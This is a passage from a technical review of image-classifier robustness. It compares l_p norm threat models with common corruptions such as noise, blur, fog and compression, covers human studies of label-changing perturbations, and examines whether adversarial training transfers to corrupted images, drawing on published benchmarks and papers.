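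For a threat model, whether the label stays correct matters more than whether a particular network errs. A robustness test should include changes that confuse a classifier but leave the label correct, so a norm is not at fault when noise and blur of equal size cause different error rates. It is at fault if labels stay correct at large distances but not at small ones, and the measurements include such a case. Brightening at severities 3, 4 and 5 has average l_2 norms of 6.85, 9.01 and 12.95. The ordinary network's accuracy averages 93.3% over all five severities, so it must average at least 88.8% over these three, even if the network made no mistakes on the first two. By contrast, the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that people often mislabelled in the studies by Sharif and colleagues had an l_2 norm of only 6. Projected displacement, a 2025 measure of how far a perturbation moves a picture towards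 other classes, is meant to distinguish such cases.

### Do the harshest corruptions hide the object?

All of these accuracies are measured against the original label, which is assumed to remain correct at every severity. Some researchers doubt this for severity 5, the highest level. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-C to test methods for editing a vision model's internal representation of a picture. The researchers leave out severity 5, judging that the damage often obscures the object so badly that classification becomes impractical.

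That judgement was made by eye and not tested in an experiment with people. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, dropped most at severity 5. A hidden object would explain the drop, but so would a weakness in the model, as the noise results on CIFAR-10-C illustrate.

The accuracy of better-trained networks gives a rough idea of how many corrupted pictures can still be labelled correctly. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all corruptions, Kireev and colleagues' ordinary network got 57.9% right and their best one 83.3%. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses among ten classes, but most of the pictures must retain enough information for the right label. On ImageNet-100 at severity 5, ordinary training gave 25.4%, and the best figure they report is 41.2%. The remaining 59% may have no recognisable object,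 or may have been too hard for a small network of 2021. The doubts about severity 5 are thus more serious for ImageNet-C than for CIFAR-10-C.

Even without severity 5, the ordinary network is at least 15 points more accurate on motion blur than on Gaussian noise, although the two corruptions have nearly the same mean l_2 distance. Over the first four severities, those distances are 3.64 for motion blur and 3.65 for Gaussian noise, even closer than with severity 5 included. Kireev and colleagues published the accuracy for single corruptions at each severity only as a graph, but the minimum gap can be calculated from the five-level averages. Over the first four levels, the network averaged at most 58.9% on Gaussian noise, assuming it got every noisy picture at severity 5 wrong, and at least 73.9% on motion blur, assuming it got every blurred picture at severity 5 right.

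### People and quality scores

A network's success shows that a picture still contains the information, but the network may use faint patterns that people overlook, so only tests with people can show whether a person would still name the object. Dodge and Karam compared people with networks in 2017. According to Kireev and colleagues, networks that matched people on clean pictures did worse than people on noisy and blurred ones. This supports the view that many network errors occur on pictures that people can still read. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested 12 kinds of corruption and found that training on one kind seldom helped with the others. Both studies are older than CIFAR-10-C, so neither measured how often people recognise its pictures at each severity.

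Engineers have also built automatic quality scores to match people's ratings of how good pictures look. If pictures that look worse were also harder to classify, these scores could replace the norm as a measure of harm. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, tested this on ImageNet-C with three networks and four scores. Two of the scores use neural networks (CLIP-IQA and ARNIQA), and two are older formulas (BRISQUE and total variation). All four use only the corrupted picture, so this is not a test of l_2 distance from the original.

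For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, Drenkow and Unberath compared the average score with the average accuracy over 50,000 pictures. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, ranged from 0.007 to 0.429. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict from the score alone whether a network would classify a single picture correctly. Given one correctly classified and one misclassified picture, the model ranked them in the right order 48% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. Separate models for each of the 1,000 classes did little better, averaging about 57%.

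Drenkow and Unberath support this result with a causal argument that is less convincing than the data. The quality score and the network's answer both depend on the picture, and neither depends on the other, so they are statistically independent once the picture is fixed. Drenkow and Unberath extend this to scores that compare a picture with its original, including the l_2 distance. But fixing the picture also fixes both the score and the answer, so this kind of independence is automatic. The two would still rise and fall together across different pictures if both responded to the same features, as Drenkow and Unberath point out. Whether a given score does this has to be measured, and these four scores barely do. Drenkow and Unberath then built a score guided by the classification task, which they report predicts accuracy much better.

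### No measurements for occlusion

CIFAR-10-C cannot show whether distance tracks the harm of occlusion, because none of its 15 main corruptions puts an opaque object in front of the scene. Kireev and colleagues did not include spatter, one of the extra corruptions, in their distance measurements.

An opaque 8 × 8 patch that changes a CIFAR-10 image by an l_2 distance of 6.9 moves it almost exactly as far as brightening at severity 3 does on average, but the patch's harm depends on what it covers. To measure that harm, researchers would have to vary the patch's position, record accuracy at each position, and ask people whether they can still name the object.

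## Can a small change alter the prediction or the correct label?

Most common corruptions are large and leave the correct label intact, but small changes can also make a classifier fail. Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. The classifier may change its prediction when the correct label stays the same, or keep its prediction when the correct label changes. Papers use the term "adversarial example" for both, but training against one failure can make the other more common.

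### When only the prediction changes

An attacker can make an ordinary network mislabel almost any picture by changing it slightly. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 95.7% of clean pictures correctly. Changes of at most 4/255 to each pixel value, half the standard radius, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

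Hendrycks and Dietterich tested whether slight changes not tailored to a network can also change its prediction. Their ImageNet-P test set, a companion to ImageNet-C, turns each ImageNet validation picture into sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others, it slowly rotates, tilts or grows brighter. In the noise sequences, each frame instead adds new, faint noise to the clean picture.

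The flip probability is the chance that a classifier's answer differs between neighbouring frames. For m sequences of n frames with one type of change c, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}_c=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x^{(i)}_j)\ne h(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

Noisy frames are compared with the clean picture instead of the previous frame. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. The table covers seven of the ten types of change, and its last column is the product of the other two.

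| Change | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.7% | 59% | 14.0% |
| Scaling | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Motion blur | 9.3% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Translation | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Zoom blur | 5.9% | 72% | 4.3% |
| Brightness | 4.9% | 62% | 3.0% |

ResNet-50's prediction changes on 4.8% of one-pixel steps, or about one and a half times on average as an image shifts by 30 pixels, even though the correct label stays the same.

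These changes look small to people, but many are not small in an l_p norm. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a change with the largest possible l_infinity norm. The flip probability also doesn't depend on the correct label. A switch between two wrong answers counts as a flip, and a classifier that labels every image "frog" has a flip probability of zero. Stability and accuracy can therefore rank networks differently. VGG-19 has a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%) but a higher mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (88.9% against 84.7%).

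A model can be stable under slight natural changes without being stable under attack, although errors on random noise are linked to nearby adversarial examples. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against l_infinity attacks, reduced prediction flips by 41% on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images, but other researchers had already shown that attackers could bypass it.

### When only the correct label changes

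A classifier is excessively invariant if it ignores changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white, so a classifier can first round each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 without losing much accuracy. This removes most l_infinity perturbations smaller than 0.5 before they reach the network. But it also removes added strokes of brightness 0.45 that turn a 1 into a 4, so the network still receives the original 1.

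Jacobsen and colleagues developed an automatic way to make such pictures, and the same five researchers extended the work in the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Their method starts from a test digit, such as an 8, and looks for the nearest training digit from another class. Before comparing, it tries rotating each training digit by up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to 6 pixels, shearing it and resizing it. These changes should not alter which digit it is.

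For the l_0 version, the program marks the pixels where the two digits differ by more than 0.5 and groups them into clusters. It then copies different combinations of clusters into the 8. A generative network, trained to produce digits of a given class, scores each result by how much it looks like the new digit. This removes unnecessary changes and halves the number of altered pixels. Successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The simpler l_infinity version moves every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

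Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. A member of the team also edited some digits by hand under the same l_infinity limits.

| Change | Method | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, about 25 pixels | Automatic | 55% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | Automatic | 21% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
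| l_infinity, 0.4 | Automatic | 37% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The 55% is probably too high for the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people agreed on the original label for 34 of the 100 l_0 pictures and reached no agreement on 18, and adding 55 to these would make 107 pictures. Under this rule, the 2019 paper gives 48 new labels for l_0, and 14 instead of 21 for l_infinity at 0.3. The higher numbers probably include every picture whose most common answer was a new digit.

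In an earlier experiment, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) showed 349 people digits altered to fool a network. People still classified about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%). So changing 25 well-chosen pixels can affect the correct label more than changing a hundred others.

### How robust networks classified the altered digits

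Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the pictures with new labels. The table compares ordinary robust accuracy, which takes the original label as correct, with the share of pictures on which the network's prediction matched the new label people gave. Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces digits to black and white and compares them with a learned model of each class.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
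|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the network's answer too. The samples are small, with 21 pictures at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% means seven pictures. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network got none of the l_infinity pictures right. The evidence that the defended networks fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that their defences caused the failure.

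A series of networks trained at l_infinity radii from 0 to 0.4 provides better evidence for that claim. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

Even a network with mathematically proven robustness often disagreed with people about the altered digits. Zhang and colleagues had built a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under any l_infinity perturbation up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. On the 100 digits altered automatically at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing.

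### Why too large a ball forces errors

If a classifier labels a picture correctly and gives the same answer throughout a ball around it, the classifier is wrong about any picture in the ball that has a different correct label. If a classifier has robust accuracy R, and a share Q of the pictures have a label-changing perturbation within the radius, then it must make this error near at least a share R + Q − 1 of the pictures. For the certified network, R is 87%. If the 50 hand-edited digits are typical, Q is at least 88%, so the network misclassifies a picture within the radius of at least 75% of the test digits.

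Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's digits being centred and upright, and to the dataset's lack of ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5, so training never penalises a network for ignoring the difference.

An invented task illustrates this. One feature is always +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign determines the correct label. A second feature is +1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the first's in the dataset, though not in the wider world. A perturbation of 0.6 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. Training against such perturbations therefore favours the unreliable second feature, which also works on test data because the two signs nearly always match there too. An attacker who reverses only the first feature's sign changes the correct label but not the classifier's prediction. In MNIST, the number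 of bright pixels may be a similarly unreliable feature, since it predicts an 8 fairly well and withstands perturbations of 0.4.

Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made networks agree with people more often, but with large radii they still did worse than an undefended network.

A classifier can change its prediction when the correct label stays the same, and also keep its prediction when the correct label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed a classifier with both faults for points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where the correct label is the sphere a point lies on. The classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates but is nearly perfect on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere until the prediction changes, or move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. Testing only whether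 predictions for the inner points are stable reveals neither fault.

### Smaller radii, and photographs instead of digits

A suitable radius that excludes every label-changing perturbation is hard to find. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a radius that suits one pair may be too large for another. Reducing the radius also excludes even more blurs.

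Even a small radius may not fully prevent excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues report that networks that withstood only l_infinity perturbations below 0.1 still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended network. The altered digits lie far outside that radius, so stability within it does not explain the errors. The defended networks seem to have become less sensitive to strokes in general, though the evidence comes only from MNIST.

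MNIST is unusual because its radii are so large. A radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the standard for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because nobody had yet trained strongly robust networks for anything harder, and they expected photographs to show the same problem once someone did. Their own examples from photographs need four times the standard radius for each dataset. At 32/255, an attacker can gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, and at 16/255 an ImageNet cat can take on the look of a shower curtain. Jacobsen and colleagues used a change of l_2 norm 23.2 to replace a tennis ball with a strawberry. That norm is slightly less than the 24.3 of a nearly invisible change, but they admit that the label is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects.

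In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, a standard radius. Attacked pictures fooled it 2,629 times, and they judged that the original label no longer fitted 727 of those pictures. That is 28% of the network's apparent failures and 7% of the whole test set. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on attacked pictures if graded against the original labels. From many training runs, they also predict that networks' accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the networks become.

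The 90% is a rough figure because only three people, all members of the team, judged the pictures. Some pictures may also have stopped fitting their labels because they became unrecognisable rather than because they now showed something else. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A standard radius that looked harmless when networks were weak may therefore look less harmless as they become more robust.

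The network changed its answer on these 727 pictures, so they are not examples of excessive invariance. They count as errors in robust accuracy even where the new answer is better than the old label. They still show that the standard ball contains pictures on which a perfectly stable classifier would be wrong. But with a robust accuracy of 74% and a share of 10%, the formula above gives a negative minimum, so the best CIFAR-10 network is not yet stable enough to make such errors unavoidable. The argument from digits also applies to photographs, but the problem is much smaller at standard radii.

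People can also be briefly misled by changes that leave the correct label alone, so a mistake made under time pressure is weak evidence that the label has changed. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) asked hurried viewers to choose between two wrong classes for a photograph, and the perturbation pushed them towards the attackers' chosen class. The influence was stronger when people answered faster. Borji objects that the effects were small, the changes were visible, and the experiment needed further controls, for instance for ordinary distortions such as blur.

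### Small in one norm, large in another

Everything so far has taken the norm as given. But the l_2 and l_infinity norms of the same perturbation can differ by a large factor:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\|\delta\|_0}\;\|\delta\|_\infty\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\;\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The two norms are equal if only one value changes, while for an ImageNet picture they can differ by a factor of 388.

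*RAMP* (2024) gives 12 as the usual l_1 radius for CIFAR-10. Three simple changes show how little this l_1 ball has in common with the standard l_2 and l_infinity balls.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | l_1 norm (limit 12) | l_2 norm (limit 0.5) | l_infinity norm (limit 0.031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 3, inside | 1.73, outside | 1, outside |
| Every value by 2/255 | 24.1, outside | 0.43, inside | 0.008, inside |
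| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4, outside | 1.74, outside | 0.031, inside |

Networks trained to resist perturbations in one norm can be weak against perturbations in another. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against l_infinity perturbations up to 0.3. It reached 91.4% robust accuracy against them but 11.3% against l_2 perturbations up to 2, hardly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against l_infinity perturbations up to 4/255 had 71.0% robust accuracy against them. The network's robust accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between that l_infinity ball and an l_1 ball of radius 7.8.

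The MNIST network at first looked robust in l_2 as well when tested with gradient attacks. Its first layer had learned to discard pixel values below about 0.3, so most background pixels had no gradient for an attack to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients showed that the network was less robust in l_2 than it had seemed.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that this conflict is unavoidable for some tasks. An example is a task with one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1 and usually matching the label, and 10,000 noisy weak features that each average +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can withstand small l_infinity perturbations, but an l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse that feature. A classifier that adds up the weak features is hardly affected by the l_1 attacker, because the sum averages +300 or −300, but an l_infinity attacker can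 reverse the sum by shifting each feature by 0.06. In their version of this task, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate of always guessing the same label.

The conflict is less extreme on real data. A CIFAR-10 network trained on the stronger attack for each image reached 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either an l_1 or an l_infinity perturbation. Without any conflict between the two, the best possible accuracy would have been 66.2%. Similar training against l_infinity perturbations and rotations with shifts gave 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller l_infinity perturbation. A threat model that allows either type of change therefore doesn't cover mixtures of the two.

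The choice of p affects the shape of the perturbations that attacks produce. For a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x, the most damaging perturbation of a given l_p norm satisfies

$$|\delta_i|\ \propto\ |w_i|^{1/(p-1)}\qquad (p>1).$$

If one pixel has twice the weight of another, the attack changes it by the same amount under l_infinity, twice as much under l_2, four times as much at p = 1.5, and about a thousand times as much at p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the attack concentrates nearly all of the change in a few pixels.

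In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) measured how the choice of p between 1 and 2 affects the sparsity and smoothness of perturbations, using nine networks and four datasets. A perturbation is sparse if most of the change is in few pixels, and smooth if it varies little between neighbouring pixels. To compare values of p fairly, they chose each radius so that the attack reduced a network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness, though the optimum varied with the network and the dataset. The common choices of 1 and 2 therefore do not necessarily produce the least conspicuous changes.

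Perturbations within the same norm limit can still have fairly different shapes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) kept the l_1 limit, capped the change to any single value, and tested three attacks on ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest change to any value fell by 80%. Clipping a finished perturbation did up to 88 percentage points worse, because the attack could not spread the lost change over other pixels.

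In one of these tests, an attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 89.0% of pictures without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The capped perturbations satisfy both the l_1 limit and the standard l_infinity limit for ImageNet. An ordinary network can fail on perturbations that are small in both norms, so the tester's choice between the two matters less for such a network. The caps affected adversarially trained networks less uniformly, and Shirian and colleagues found no single cap that suited every attack and network.

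## Does training inside a norm ball help against blur, compression and occlusion?

Norm-ball training helps somewhat against JPEG compression and some blurs, but it reduces accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. Almost every common corruption lies far outside the ball used in training, so it is not obvious why the training should help. The best argument that it should help is based on random noise.

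### How errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a network's errors on noisy pictures and its errors under attack have the same cause. Suppose that near a picture x, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at an l_2 distance D. Now add Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and this part is a single random number with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds D:

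$$\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 38.8 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture. If a network fails on 1% of noisy ImageNet pictures, its nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the clean picture than a typical noisy picture is. This is why a network can seem fairly robust to noise and still fail under tiny attacks.

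The same formula gives a reason to expect transfer. If adversarial training doubled D from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate in this noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent found. Most pictures fell close to the formula's prediction. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong class found one at 0.024, so a flat boundary is only a rough approximation.

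Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies cause errors, and μ is below one half, the theorem implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For example, if σ is 0.1 and the median distance is at least 0.5, at most one noisy copy in about 3.5 million can be misclassified. However, the theorem applies to distances from noisy copies, while norm-ball training usually protects the clean picture.

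Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand l_infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Such networks can learn to discard faint pixel values, as Tramèr and Boneh found for a similar one. This protects clean digits from perturbations within the ball without moving the decision boundary farther away in general. Ford and colleagues treat Mądry's network as an exception because its boundary is far from flat.

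### Why the argument does not cover blur

Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. Whichever way the boundary faces, the noise is almost equally likely to push towards it, so moving the boundary further away always reduces errors. Blurring a given picture at a given strength produces only one perturbation b. It causes an error if

$$\|b\|_2\cos\theta>D,$$

where θ is the angle between b and the shortest path to the boundary. Training changes D, but it also changes which features the network uses, and so it changes θ.

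Defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C has an average l_2 norm of 1.63. Suppose a picture's distance D from the decision boundary is 0.23, and the angle θ between the blur and the direction to the boundary has a cosine of 0.1. An average blur then moves the picture 0.16 towards the boundary, and the label stays correct. If training doubles D to 0.46 but also turns the boundary so that cos θ becomes 0.3, the same blur moves the picture 0.49 towards it and causes an error. The network is then more robust to noise and small attacks but less robust to this blur. A larger D guarantees a correct label only for blurs with a norm below D, and hardly any benchmark blur is that small.

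Whether norm-ball training helps against blur, fog or compression therefore depends on how it changes the network's features, and researchers can only learn this by testing.

### Small radii work better than the usual ones

Several earlier studies concluded that adversarial training does not help against common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues point out that these studies used existing robust networks and never adjusted the radius. They trained ResNet-18 networks at many radii and found that the radius determines whether adversarial training helps. With an l_infinity radius of 1/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training and 73.8% for the usual radius of 8/255.

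Training with a larger radius lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and a network that misclassifies a clean picture will seldom classify the corrupted version correctly. The most robust network on an l_p leaderboard is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for corrupted photographs.

The table shows each method's results at its best radius. For comparison, it includes a version of AugMix that also penalises a network for giving different answers to differently altered copies of a picture.

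| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| l_infinity adversarial | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| l_2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

The gain of almost nine points on CIFAR-10-C shrinks on ImageNet-100 to 0.9 points for l_2 and 0.2 for l_infinity. Kireev and colleagues give no repeated runs for these ImageNet-100 networks, so the smaller gain may be due to chance. AugMix does better on both datasets without lowering clean accuracy. Mintun and colleagues showed that part of its advantage comes from training pictures that resemble the test corruptions. Norm-ball training has no such overlap, so its gain on CIFAR-10-C is better evidence about unfamiliar corruptions. Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its score on the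 test corruptions, but they report that choosing it on the benchmark's extra corruptions gave the same results.

The best l_2 training radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, less than a quarter of the average norm of the mildest defocus blur. The training therefore improves accuracy on pictures far outside the ball. Robustness against attackers, however, fades soon beyond the training radius, because an attacker can still find the most harmful direction, while a corruption changes the picture in a direction unrelated to the network's weaknesses.

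The best l_2 radius for training varies by corruption. It was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

Norm-ball training also made networks less overconfident on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Calibration error, the average gap between a network's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 16.6% to 10.5% with l_2 training. On ImageNet-100, it fell slightly with l_2 training but rose from 10.0% to 12.4% with l_infinity training. Calibration error kept falling as the radius grew, even where accuracy also fell. Low calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that a network copes well with corruption, since a network that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but classifies no better than chance.

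Training on Gaussian noise might seem a simpler way to get the same benefit. Its loss is an average over random perturbations, nearly all of which have length σ√d:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2=\sigma\sqrt d}\,\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

Training on random noise minimises an average loss, which does not control the loss for shorter perturbations, so a network can do badly on noise weaker than the noise it trained on. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it limits the worst loss anywhere in the ball. Adding Gaussian noise to every training picture gave 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, less than either kind of adversarial training. Adding it to half of them gave 85.0%, but the comparison with adversarial training favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

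### Which corruptions become easier?

Results differ greatly between corruptions, which the averages don't show. The next table compares CIFAR-10-C accuracies from the l_2 training by Kireev and colleagues with those Ford and colleagues obtained for a larger network. Mądry and colleagues had trained that network at an l_infinity radius of 8/255.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-18 | l_2 radius 0.1 | Ordinary Wide ResNet | l_infinity radius 8/255 |
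|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 77.2% | 85.4% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 92.2% | 77.0% |

Both experiments show a clear gain for JPEG compression and large losses for fog and reduced contrast. Their results conflict for defocus blur and for the overall effect of training at 8/255, which raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9% for the larger network but lowered it slightly for the ResNet-18. The networks, training settings and lists of corruptions all differ, so each result could be right for its own network.

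The larger network's gain comes from four of the 15 corruptions that Ford and colleagues list. Accuracy rises by 15 to 24 points on the three kinds of noise, and by 29 points on frosted-glass blur, whose random pixel swaps resemble noise. On the other 11 corruptions, the adversarially trained network is on average 1.5 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

Among the other blurs, accuracy rises from 75.3% to 82.1% on Gaussian blur and from 79.9% to 82.8% on zoom blur, but falls from 81.2% to 80.5% on motion blur. These changes are small partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The mildest fog hardly affects the ordinary network, which labels 94.9% of those pictures correctly, while the adversarially trained network labels 86.8% correctly and so starts about eight points behind. It is only two points behind on defocus blur and less than one on motion blur,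 so blur must reduce its accuracy less than it reduces the ordinary network's.

This may explain the disagreement about defocus blur. At the small radius Kireev and colleagues used, training lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the greater tolerance of blur outweighs this loss. At 8/255 the loss is larger and cancels the benefit.

The losses on fog and contrast are too large to explain this way. From the mildest fog to the thickest, the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls from 86.8% to 44.2%, while the ordinary network's falls from 94.9% to 76.6%. At the lowest contrast, the adversarially trained network reaches 55.3% and the ordinary network 85.7%. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training hurt performance on fog and contrast even at their smallest l_2 radius, 0.01, so choosing a smaller radius does not remove this weakness.

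### Coarse and fine patterns

A likely explanation lies in spatial frequency, which Yin and colleagues (2019) used to study networks in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, like those in JPEG compression but extending over the whole picture. The effect of a perturbation on a weighted sum of pixels then splits up by pattern:

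$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_f \hat w_f\,\hat\delta_f,$$

where ŵ_f is the weight on pattern f and δ̂_f is the amount by which the perturbation changes it. A corruption does damage where both numbers are large.

In photographs, coarse patterns are usually strong and fine ones weak. Suppose a coarse pattern has strength +1 in pictures of one class and −1 in pictures of the other, and a fine pattern has strength +0.05 and −0.05 respectively. A network trained normally can use both. But an attacker with an l_2 budget of 0.1 can flip the fine pattern from +0.05 to −0.05, or the reverse, and can only weaken the coarse one from 1 to 0.9. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to rely on the coarse pattern.

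Such a network should tolerate corruptions that mainly change fine detail. Noise adds fine patterns, while JPEG compression and pixelation remove or distort them. Accuracy on all three rises in the experiment by Ford and colleagues. Blur also removes fine detail, but strong blur weakens coarser patterns too, which fits the smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy on blurred images. Fog adds a smooth, uneven brightness to the picture, which changes the coarse patterns the network now depends on.

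Reduced contrast needs a further step, because it weakens coarse and fine patterns by the same factor. If c is the fraction of the contrast that remains, two pictures at distance R end up at distance cR:

$$\|c\,x_1-c\,x_2\|_2=c\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2 .$$

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences between images. When contrast is low, the differences between a cat and a dog are small, so the network may miss them. Fog also lowers contrast, so it probably does harm in this way too.

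Training on Gaussian noise provides some support for this account, since noise also hides faint patterns. Ford and colleagues trained one network on noise with standard deviations up to 0.1 and another on noise up to 0.4. Accuracy on reduced contrast fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 58.9% and 41.5% respectively, while accuracy on JPEG-compressed images rose to 90.0% and 82.9%. However, these experiments did not directly measure which frequencies the networks used.

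### Noise followed by light compression

A network that has learned to tolerate one corruption may fail when a second, much milder one follows it. ImageNet-C is an accidental example because its images are stored with light compression. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, then tested it on the stored images and on uncompressed ones they generated themselves.

| Training | Gaussian noise, uncompressed | Gaussian noise, stored as JPEG |
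|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| On Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Compression reduces the benefit of noise training from 27 points to fewer than four. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network got 57% of the uncompressed pictures right but only 10% of the compressed ones, although people can hardly see the difference. Compression changes the noise so that it no longer looks like the noise in training. The result shows that success on noise, where the argument for transfer is strongest, may not hold once cameras and websites compress pictures to store them. It does not show that adversarial training is equally fragile, because this network was not trained inside a norm ball.

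### Transfer to optimised distortions

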